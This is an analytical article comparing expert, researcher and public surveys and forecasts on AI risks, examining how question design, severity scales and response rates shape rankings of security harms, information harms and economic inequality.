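The proportional falls give some idea of how much is arithmetic. If arithmetic explained everything, all risks should fall by roughly the same proportion. Power concentration falls by nearly the same proportion as weapons and cyberattacks, so when measured in percentage points it looks harder to reduce than it really is. But competitive dynamics loses more than half of its probability and environmental harm less than a third, although they start at almost the same level. Experts apparently see some risks as easier to reduce than others. The idea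 that work is already under way is harder to apply, because the business-as-usual scenario includes existing practices. That idea would make sense if experts credited the mitigation scenario with measures that were planned but not yet in place.

Security harms would plausibly be easier to reduce because a developer's safeguards can limit a model's use for malware, weapons and disinformation at the same time, while no such safeguard stops wages from falling. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, structural problems such as market concentration and the replacement of human labour may also call for competition policy and labour protections. The panel held governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for nearly all the risks. One panellist disagreed about jobs, arguing that nobody expects makers of solar cells to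 look after redundant coal miners, and that call centres which adopt chatbots should protect or retrain their own staff.

It is also unclear what the experts counted as a pragmatic mitigation. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and accept that panellists may have imagined different policies. One panellist assumed that such measures "target safety, not competition". Another thought that correcting the dominance of a few AI companies would take "a regulatory intervention of unprecedented scale", which is probably too large to count as pragmatic. An expert who pictured safety tests and model safeguards would expect them to do little for a laid-off clerk. The 11% for inequality may therefore partly reflect experts leaving out taxes, retraining and unemployment insurance.

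The study did not cover which mitigations would work or what they would cost. Its ranking reflects how dangerous experts consider each risk, and money might do more good if spent on a smaller risk that is cheap to fix.

### The experts' top three concerns

In a separate question, all panellists, whatever their expertise, could choose up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them over the same five years. Panellists most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power concentration (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). The gap between first and fifth is at most about 14 people.

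Weapons and cyberattacks, power concentration and dangerous capabilities are in the top five on both measures, which is some evidence that they don't rank high only because specialists exaggerated their own subjects. Information harms rank higher on this question, taking two of the top five places, while competitive dynamics drops out of the top five. Inequality and unemployment is outside the top five on both. The largest mismatch that Saeri and colleagues mention is overreliance on AI, which ranks eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. They suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

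The comments support the second suggestion. Panellists chose their three risks on different grounds, so the percentages combine answers to several different questions. One panellist picked risks that were already happening and likely to get worse. Another left out likely harms that governments and companies would probably bring under control, and chose ones that might be irreversible. A panellist who feared the "slow burn effect of mass labor displacement" expected it to lead to lower tax receipts, large government deficits and civil unrest.

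Because each expert had only three choices, similar risks could also split the vote. Someone worried about AI's economic effects could choose power concentration, the devaluation of human effort, or inequality and unemployment, but choosing all three would leave no votes for other risks.

### A severity scale without wages or jobs

The severity scale has ten columns, one for each area of harm. Five cover physical injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover privacy, differential treatment, democratic norms, human and civil rights, and toxic or malicious content. MIT FutureTech has published the full scale. Three of the ten columns, slightly shortened, look like this:

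| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
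| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more, economic collapse | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Security harms fit several columns well. A cyberattack on a power grid could kill people, black out cities and cost billions. Information harms fall under toxic or malicious content, where the top level is a "global breakdown of truth and trust". Destabilisation has no category of its own among the 24 risks, but it appears under democratic norms as a possible result of any of them.

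No column covers wages, unemployment or the distribution of income. The closest are financial loss and differential treatment, but differential treatment concerns discrimination, such as a lender's bias against one ethnic group. If AI cut the pay of every clerk in the country by 10%, an expert would have to record the total lost income as a financial loss. If profits rose while wages stayed the same, inequality would increase, but there might be no loss to record.

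Where a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were instructed to use the highest severity level. This favours risks that could score highly on any of several types of harm. An attack can reach the top level through any one of deaths, infrastructure damage, property damage or financial losses, while a harm that is substantial in six areas is still rated as substantial.

The money column also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Catastrophic losses originally started at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey beforehand thought this was too low because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion without changing the level below. They didn't add a sixth level to fill the gap because they thought it would make the survey harder to answer without making it much more precise. One panellist asked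 which level to choose for a loss between the two figures.

It is also unclear whether the amounts refer to a single event or to the total over five years. In comments on fraud and cyberattacks, participants mention a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and assert that AI has already passed it. An expert who believes this should put nearly all 100 points on catastrophe, while one who imagines a single enormous attack might put 5 there. Their average would reflect neither view. The FBI's figures don't support the assertion, at least for the United States. At the 2025 rate of $893 million in reported AI-related losses, the five-year total would be about $4.5 billion, which is severe but well short of catastrophic.

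### The million engineers

One panellist called the question on inequality and unemployment "severely flawed". Suppose 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 a year each lose a year's work because of generative AI. Their lost pay is $10 million, which already counts as substantial harm. Now suppose the same happens to a million software engineers who earn $100,000:

1,000,000 × $100,000 = $100 billion

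This meets the threshold for the catastrophic level, which also includes a million deaths. Yet the engineers might all have new jobs a year later, and everyone else might have better and cheaper software. The panellist thought such a loss was "entirely possible in benign or flourishing paths for the future".

The arithmetic is correct, and the threshold is even lower than the example makes it seem. Americans earn more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so $100 billion is less than 0.2% of what they will earn over the five years. If Edlich and Slok's estimate of $28 billion a year in lost pay is correct, the losses would reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe in under four years.

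The scale counts losses but ignores gains. Another panellist, commenting on AI systems that work worse for some groups of people, asked whether one company's gain should cancel out another's loss, and whether experts should compare the outcome with a world without AI. Ignoring gains makes sense for theft, because few people would count a fraudster's profit as a benefit to society. It is harder to justify when customers pay less because a company needs fewer engineers. But if the scale subtracted all gains, it would record no loss when AI moved $100 billion from workers to shareholders, even though that transfer would increase inequality.

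The example also makes the panel's answers hard to interpret. Only 200,000 engineers out of work for the full five years would lose $100 billion in pay. If the experts had counted lost pay this way, many of them would probably have put the probability of catastrophe far above 11%, even with mitigations. Perhaps they expected very few job losses by 2030. More likely, many of them had in mind something closer to economic collapse, which the scale also gives as an example of catastrophic harm. The scale's lower levels refer to "direct financial loss", which may have led some experts to leave out wages. The 11% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that AI will cost workers $100 billion.

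Saeri and colleagues do not reply to this objection directly. They accept that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social and economic changes, which could bias the ratings, and that experts may have had different paths to the same level in mind. The comments on power concentration show such differences. One panellist rated it partly by what investors would lose if dominant companies forced AI start-ups to close or sell cheaply. Another pointed to the ten largest companies' 38% share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Neither is close to authoritarian lock-in, but the 18% figure combines all such answers.

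### Self-selected experts, overlapping categories and high probabilities

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about AI than experts in general, and they may be most worried about the risks they work on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they chose specialists because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

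Panellists decided for themselves where they were experts, which weakens that defence. The 272 of them claimed expertise 2,296 times, an average of more than eight of the 24 risks each. Few people have deep knowledge of eight fields as different as fraud, interpretability and labour markets. But generalists are less likely to exaggerate one favourite risk, so the breadth of the claims also makes the bias less worrying.

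Experts overstating their own risks would change the ranking only if some groups did so more than others, and the study has no way to test this. Sixty-six panellists claimed expertise in inequality and unemployment. Panellists needed to have worked on AI governance and risk, which many labour economists would not have done, so the people who know most about wages may be missing. Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power concentration, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

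The study splits economic inequality between two main categories. Its definition of power concentration includes "inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality", while inequality and unemployment covers automated jobs and worse working conditions. Some of the support for treating power concentration as a major risk therefore also applies to economic inequality. Because the same future could count in both categories, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one of them, with mitigations, is between 11%, if the two kinds of catastrophe always occur together, and 22%, if they never do. The study also splits security harms between two categories, one for weapons and cyberattacks and one for dangerous capabilities. The same calculation gives 12% to 24% for these, so merging the categories on both sides would give similar probabilities.

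The experts rated harm over five years, to 2030, which lowers the ratings of harms that build up slowly, even if people can only prevent them by acting early. One panellist chose loss of human agency as a top concern because "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might lie in the next five years, though the worst cases themselves could come later.

The experts' probabilities are also far higher than those from forecasting tournaments, where estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournaments set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. This must explain part of the gap, but they also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

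The researchers defend the panel's answers by saying that they agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, since a forecast of 2.2% would be within a factor of ten of the panel's 21.5%. The forecasting question they cite, from the platform Metaculus, is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Its financial threshold is twice as high as the panel's, but its death threshold is a thousand times lower, so similar probabilities would not show that the panel's are well calibrated.

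## Two large surveys of AI researchers and how the question shaped the ranking

The Delphi panel consisted mostly of people who work on AI governance and risk. Two other surveys, each at least ten times as large, went to people who publish AI research. In one, researchers were almost as concerned about inequality as about dangerous groups making engineered viruses. In the other, researchers named malicious use as their greatest worry nearly three times as often as inequality. Much of this difference probably comes from differences in the questions. Both teams collected answers before AI agents that carry out long tasks were widely used, so the results are a poor guide to what researchers think in late 2026.

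### AI Impacts, October 2023: how much concern does each scenario deserve?

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

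A random subset of 1,345 researchers rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved in the next thirty years, choosing from no concern, a little, substantial or extreme. The table follows the order in which Grace and colleagues chart the scenarios, by the share of researchers who chose "extreme". They give exact combined shares for "substantial" and "extreme" for only six scenarios. The other five lie between 30% and 71%.

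| Order by "extreme" | Scenario (shortened) | "Substantial" or "extreme" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals | 71% |
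| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| 6 | Biased AI makes unjust situations worse | |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | |
| 8 | People spend more time with AI and less with each other | |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | |
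| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in life | |

Inequality ranks above engineered viruses if only "extreme" answers are counted, but below them if "substantial" answers are included too. The two-point gap in the last column amounts to about 27 people and could easily be due to chance. Information harms rank first by both measures.

The choice of scenarios also matters. The only scenario about attacks concerns weapons, and none covers cyberattacks or ordinary job losses. A researcher who expected AI to put a tenth of office workers out of work could express that only through the scenario on inequality (which 71% considered a serious concern) or the one on near-full automation (47%).

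### University College London, mid-2024: what worries you most?

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers whose AI papers had appeared on a large preprint site since 2020. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses. Researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

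Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by "misuse" (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Power concentration had 3.9%, inequality 3.8% and existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, 3.4%.

The categories are so small that their ranking depends on how they are grouped. The next table combines them into groups similar to those used for the Delphi study. The sums are upper limits because an answer that belongs to two categories counts twice.

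| Group | Categories included | Largest category | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic inequality harms and power concentration | Jobs, inequality, power concentration | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Security harms and fraud | Malicious use, security, fraud | 10.6% | 12.7% |
| The same, with "misuse" | As above, plus "misuse" | 10.6% | 22.6% |
| Information harms | Misinformation, manipulation, low-quality AI content, AI content that people cannot tell from human work | 8.8% | 12.5% |
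| Loss of control over advanced AI | Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears, disempowerment | 4.0% | 12.0% |

The amount of double counting is known for one set of categories. The shares for malicious use, "misuse", overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but O’Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. If jobs, inequality and power concentration overlap to the same degree, about 14% of answers would mention at least one of those three. Their true overlap may be larger, since a fear that a few companies will take all the profits could count as both inequality and power concentration.

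Jobs, inequality and power concentration each rank below malicious use, but together they may well exceed it. Whether they exceed all security harms depends on how the 9.9% of answers coded as "misuse" are counted. The UCL team defined this category as incorrect or inappropriate use, which need not be deliberate, but its sample answer, about a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", sounds like a fear of criminals. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of those worried about misuse described specific cases, so it was unclear whom they feared and what they expected to happen. The malicious use category may also include some economic concerns, since its sample answer mentions "profit-hungry corporations" along with armed forces. The survey therefore doesn't show whether more researchers worry about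 attacks or about economic harm.

Grouping also affects the result that got the most attention, the 3% of answers about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this figure as a corrective to the field of AI safety, which they think gives too much weight to speculative long-term risks. But another 4.0% of answers were about aligning or controlling AI, and up to 12% fall in the last row of the table, about the same share as information harms. Karanam concedes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

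### Why the two questions give different rankings

Researchers could call all eleven scenarios extreme on the AI Impacts question, but could name only one worry on the UCL question. If 100 researchers all considered inequality a serious problem, but each thought some other harm was slightly worse, the AI Impacts results would show 100% concerned about inequality and the UCL results would show 0%.

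The UCL respondents answered both kinds of question, and their answers show this effect. A large majority agreed that they worried AI would harm some members of the public more than others, and that it would benefit some more than others, but only 3.8% gave inequality as their main worry.

They also picked possible negative impacts from a list, most often disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. When answering an open question, 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. Some of the answers under malicious use were presumably about cybercrime too, but it seems to rank higher when people see it on a list. Open questions are also biased, towards whatever annoys people in their daily work. Up to a tenth of researchers named hype or the public's poor understanding of AI, which would be unlikely to rank near the top of a list ordered by damage.

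Neither question measures severity. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might worry people because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that their data can't separate these reasons. The 86% for false information could reflect a belief that deepfakes are certain to spread and will do moderate damage. The Delphi panel's ratings fit that reading, since false information had the lowest probability of catastrophe among its top five. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a critic on the forum LessWrong thought the researchers' worries were "in all the wrong places" and that deepfakes should not come first, but suggested that the answers might show what people find "concerning" rather than what they think is likely.

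The answers also don't show when respondents expected each harm. The AI Impacts question covers the years to 2053 without distinguishing harm in 2025 from harm in 2050, and the UCL question has no time horizon. Of two respondents who named jobs, one may have been thinking of the next recession and the other of the 2040s.

AI Impacts asked separately when machines could replace human workers, but the answers depended heavily on the wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why they are 69 years apart. The survey therefore leaves it unclear whether near-full automation could leave people economically powerless within many current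 workers' careers or only in the next century.

### Disputes over framing, probabilities and response rates

Most criticism of the AI Impacts survey concerns its questions about human extinction, for which the median probability was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several AI researchers who objected. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for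 forecasts treats them as having privileged knowledge and hides how uncertain they are.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. Also, if people preoccupied with extinction had dominated the sample, the two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals would probably have ranked higher than seventh and tenth out of eleven.

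The complaint about framing applies more strongly to the list of scenarios, since AI Impacts chose what was on it. Respondents could add an "other" scenario, but only 115 did. The UCL team avoided this problem by letting people answer in their own words, but it then had to interpret the answers.

Dietterich doubted that most respondents had based their probabilities on a careful risk analysis. Grace agrees that the numbers are rough and shouldn't be treated as reliable forecasts, but she argues that every policy on AI rests on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are better than unstated ones. A study by Karger and colleagues raises another problem. College graduates gave probabilities of extinction from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that someone who believed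 in a one-in-a-million risk would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This addresses rounding, but many people may still have no stable number in mind, in which case their answers depend on how the question is worded. The concern ratings avoid this problem because they don't ask for numbers, but that also means nobody can use them to calculate expected harm.

The teams also disagree about response rates, and their figures measure different things. AI Impacts reports 15% for its own survey and 4% for UCL's, while UCL reports 7.6% for its own.

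| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Completed it | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the results | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports a 15% response rate, which counts everyone who answered at least one question and leaves out 1,607 email addresses that didn't work. UCL's 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. In every row of the table, AI Impacts' response rate was at least twice UCL's, probably because AI Impacts sent more reminders and paid respondents $50, while UCL paid nothing.

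A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. A commenter under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected this had happened, because researchers who don't worry about AI might never have opened the survey. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People from industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, as the whole sample. O’Donovan and colleagues report no comparison with non-respondents but accept that some self-selection is likely.

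These checks are reassuring about extinction, but they say less about the order of the other harms. Suppose people concerned about a harm were 1.5 times as likely to respond as people who weren't, which is about the size of the difference between men and women. If a share *s* of respondents is concerned, the share among all researchers is then:

(s ÷ 1.5) ÷ (s ÷ 1.5 + 1 − s)

This correction lowers the figure for false information from 86% to 80%, which is still the highest. It lowers the figure for engineered viruses from 73% to 64%, well below the 71% for inequality if that figure has no such bias. False information's first place in the AI Impacts ranking is therefore fairly secure, but inequality could rank above or below engineered viruses.

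AI Impacts' choice of which researchers to invite may have affected the survey's rating of inequality more than the number who replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics and fairness. Researchers who study discrimination and unequal access often publish at those conferences, and they would plausibly rate inequality higher.

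Critics also pointed to the survey's funders, which include Open Philanthropy, a foundation that backs work on existential risk. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of slanting the results, but the interests of AI Impacts and its funders may still help explain why the list had two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals and none about ordinary layoffs.

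### Experts and the public

O'Donovan and colleagues took their list of negative impacts from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, which let them compare the researchers' answers with the public's. Both groups had the same top three. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while the researchers ranked reduced social interaction fourth. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries, although those in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest.

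The groups were much further apart on benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public, and 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, against 28% of the public. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and, according to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public. People can evidently agree on which harms come first and still disagree about how worrying AI is overall.

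In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked about likelihood and impact separately, which neither of the large surveys did. They gave the same 18 scenarios to 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters. The experts had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences, and their response rate was 1.5% (120 of 8,000 invited).

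Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, but the two groups ranked them in a similar order. Both considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, though more damaging if they happened. Economic risks fell in the middle on both scales. A single question about "concern" would not show this difference between likelihood and damage.

Voters and experts differed most clearly in their relative ratings of misuse and existential risk. Voters considered misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, more likely and especially more damaging than experts did, even after allowing for voters' higher ratings in general. They also thought existential risks more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts may play down risks they could be helping to cause, or that voters may react to vivid subjects such as terrorism, but they can't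 tell from their data which explanation is right.

Voters and experts differed on economic harm mainly in how they related it to other harms. Voters who expected severe damage from AI cyberattacks or a collapse of reliable information also tended to expect severe economic damage, such as a financial meltdown. Experts' ratings did not show this link. Voters may see a cyberattack as a threat to their savings, but the same correlation would appear if some voters rated every harm as severe.

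The evidence on inequality itself is more limited. Neither study reports a clear gap between experts and the public on how unequally AI's gains will be shared, so the nearest comparison is between the AI Impacts survey and opinion polls on jobs. In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of researchers were concerned about near-full automation that leaves most people powerless. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 50% of the public worried about AI replacing jobs, and in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68% of American voters worried about mass unemployment. The figures on false information were closer, with 86% of researchers concerned about it and 85% of the public in the YouGov poll worried about deepfakes.

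Grace and colleagues suggest that people worry less about more extreme scenarios because they consider them less likely. This could explain why the researchers' figure is the lowest, but it doesn't explain the two polls, in which more people worried about mass unemployment than about the less extreme scenario of some jobs being replaced.

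## Forecasts in deaths, dollars, jobs and wealth shares

Readers can check a forecast that Americans will report $46 billion of cybercrime losses for 2031 against the FBI's figures for that year, but they can't check whether engineered viruses deserved "extreme" concern in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has collected checkable forecasts for both security harms and inequality. The median forecasters expect faster AI progress to make both worse, and they don't clearly expect either to come first.

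### The panel and its scenarios

The security forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members have answered a new set of questions roughly every month since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they sought prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Of the 339 they recruited, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. About 60 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

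Many questions are about what will happen if AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerk. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so the economy could change little even in the rapid one if few employers use it.

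*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same three scenarios in a separate survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

Only one scenario can come true, so nobody will be able to test the forecasts for the other two. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. If a catastrophe does not happen by 2050, that result is consistent with both a 5% forecast and a 0.5% forecast. Checking forecasts against results therefore works much better for cybercrime losses than for catastrophes.

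The table shows median forecasts. The first two rows come from LEAP's experts in May and June 2026, and the rest come from the economists in the other survey.

| Outcome | Recent figure | 2030, slow | 2030, rapid | 2050, slow | 2050, rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by that year | | 0.08% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI (forecasts for 2031) | $20.9 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion | | |
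| Annual US economic growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| US adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| US unemployment rate | about 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of US output | 55.5% | 55% | 52% | 52% | 45% |
| Share of US wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 80.0% |

### Deaths, cybercrime and authoritarian rule

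LEAP also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, without specifying a scenario. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters give even odds that it will come by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. Multiplying those odds by the experts' 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

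The Delphi panel was much more pessimistic than LEAP's experts. It gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. LEAP's experts gave a lower probability to an event that had to kill only 50 people, could have any AI cause, and could happen up to a year later. The Delphi panel may have counted damage that built up over several incidents, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

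The 62% forecast covers accidents as well as attacks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists most often expected AI to cause such an event through errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. An AI error that caused a train crash with 50 deaths would count.

The two thresholds are also far apart in value. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so 50 deaths equate to $650 million, less than a hundredth of $100 billion. Most of the 62% therefore probably consists of events that would be terrible for those involved but would hardly affect a country. An advantage of the low threshold is that such an event may well happen soon enough for the forecasters to be scored on it.

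LEAP's question about a global catastrophe has the opposite problem, because it requires more than a tenth of humanity, currently over 800 million people, to die within five years. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, so it would not have counted. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed 20 million people would meet the 50-death threshold but fall far short of the 10% threshold, so these forecasts give little information about how likely such an epidemic is.

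The median expert's probability of this larger catastrophe by 2100 is 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Spread evenly over each period, the rapid-progress forecasts amount to about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. Experts apparently think the danger in a rapid scenario would begin before the middle of the century.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because governments and society get less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow so large, as some expected smaller disasters to act as warnings and prompt protective rules first. They also disagreed about what counts as AI-related. The median expert attributed two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming part of every route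 to catastrophe, and that a war or pandemic without it is therefore hard to imagine. Someone who treats war and pandemics as separate dangers could expect the same number of deaths but attribute far fewer of them to AI.

The cybercrime forecasts are less alarming when compared with recent growth. Reported losses would have to grow by about 22% a year to reach $70 billion in 2031, and by about 14% a year to reach $46 billion. They grew by about 32% a year between 2021 and 2025. So even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expects growth to slow, though experts give a one-in-four chance that losses will be $93 billion or more.

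The gap between the scenarios may not be entirely due to AI. For 2026, the median expert forecast losses of $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. The year was already nearly half over, so new AI models could hardly have added $6 billion in the remaining months. Perhaps some panellists took "rapid" as a hint that criminals were already using AI more than they had thought, or as a sign of a more dangerous world.

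In its question on destabilisation, LEAP asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. The index now puts two in that category, China and Russia, and the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, experts see about a 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five. Reaching four would mean that two of the other eight had turned authoritarian. Panellists with higher forecasts argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. The 25% figure is much higher than any probability in the catastrophe forecasts, and the people of two large countries would feel the effects for years.

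### Growth, jobs and the division of income

On average, the economists in Karger's survey gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. They expect the changes in the rapid scenario to be large but not unprecedented. Growth would approach the rate of the postwar boom, and labour-force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, would fall to a level last seen before most women had paid jobs. The richest tenth of households last held 80% of American wealth in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

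Unemployment hardly changes in these forecasts because the official rate counts only people who are looking for work. Someone who gives up looking leaves the labour force and disappears from it. Participation is therefore the better measure of lost work here. By 2050 it is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that comes to:

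0.042 × 270 million ≈ 11 million people

Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million jobs lost due to AI, and attribute the rest of the decline mainly to an ageing population. They warn that a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too. "Lost jobs" may also be too gloomy a description, because participation would fall in the same way if AI made people richer and some of them retired early.

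The forecasts also roughly indicate who would gain. The next table combines the economists' median forecasts for growth and for workers' share of output, with American output in 2025 set at 100.

| Year and scenario | Income of workers | Everything else, mainly income from capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
| 2030, slow | 60.7 | 49.7 |
| 2030, rapid | 61.2 | 56.5 |
| 2050, slow | 85.3 | 78.7 |
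| 2050, rapid | 103.8 | 126.9 |

In 2030, workers as a group earn about the same in the rapid and slow scenarios, and almost all the extra output from rapid progress goes to owners of capital. By 2050, workers earn about a fifth more than under slow progress, while capital income is about three-fifths higher. Economists asked directly about the typical household also expected it to gain, with a median income after inflation of $100,000 in the rapid scenario and about $92,000 in the slow one. On average, then, rapid progress does little harm if harm is measured by lost income, but a great deal if it is measured by the gap between workers and owners.

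The AI experts expect more growth than the economists do, and a more unequal division of it. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, they forecast annual growth of 5.3%, compared with the economists' 3.5%. But they also expect 8% unemployment instead of 6%, a workers' share of 40% instead of 45%, and a typical household income of $95,000 instead of $100,000. The two groups' wealth share forecasts are almost identical, at 80%. They also give the rapid scenario similar odds, 16% among AI experts and 14% among economists, which contradicts the popular idea that economists don't believe in powerful AI, at least for this sample.

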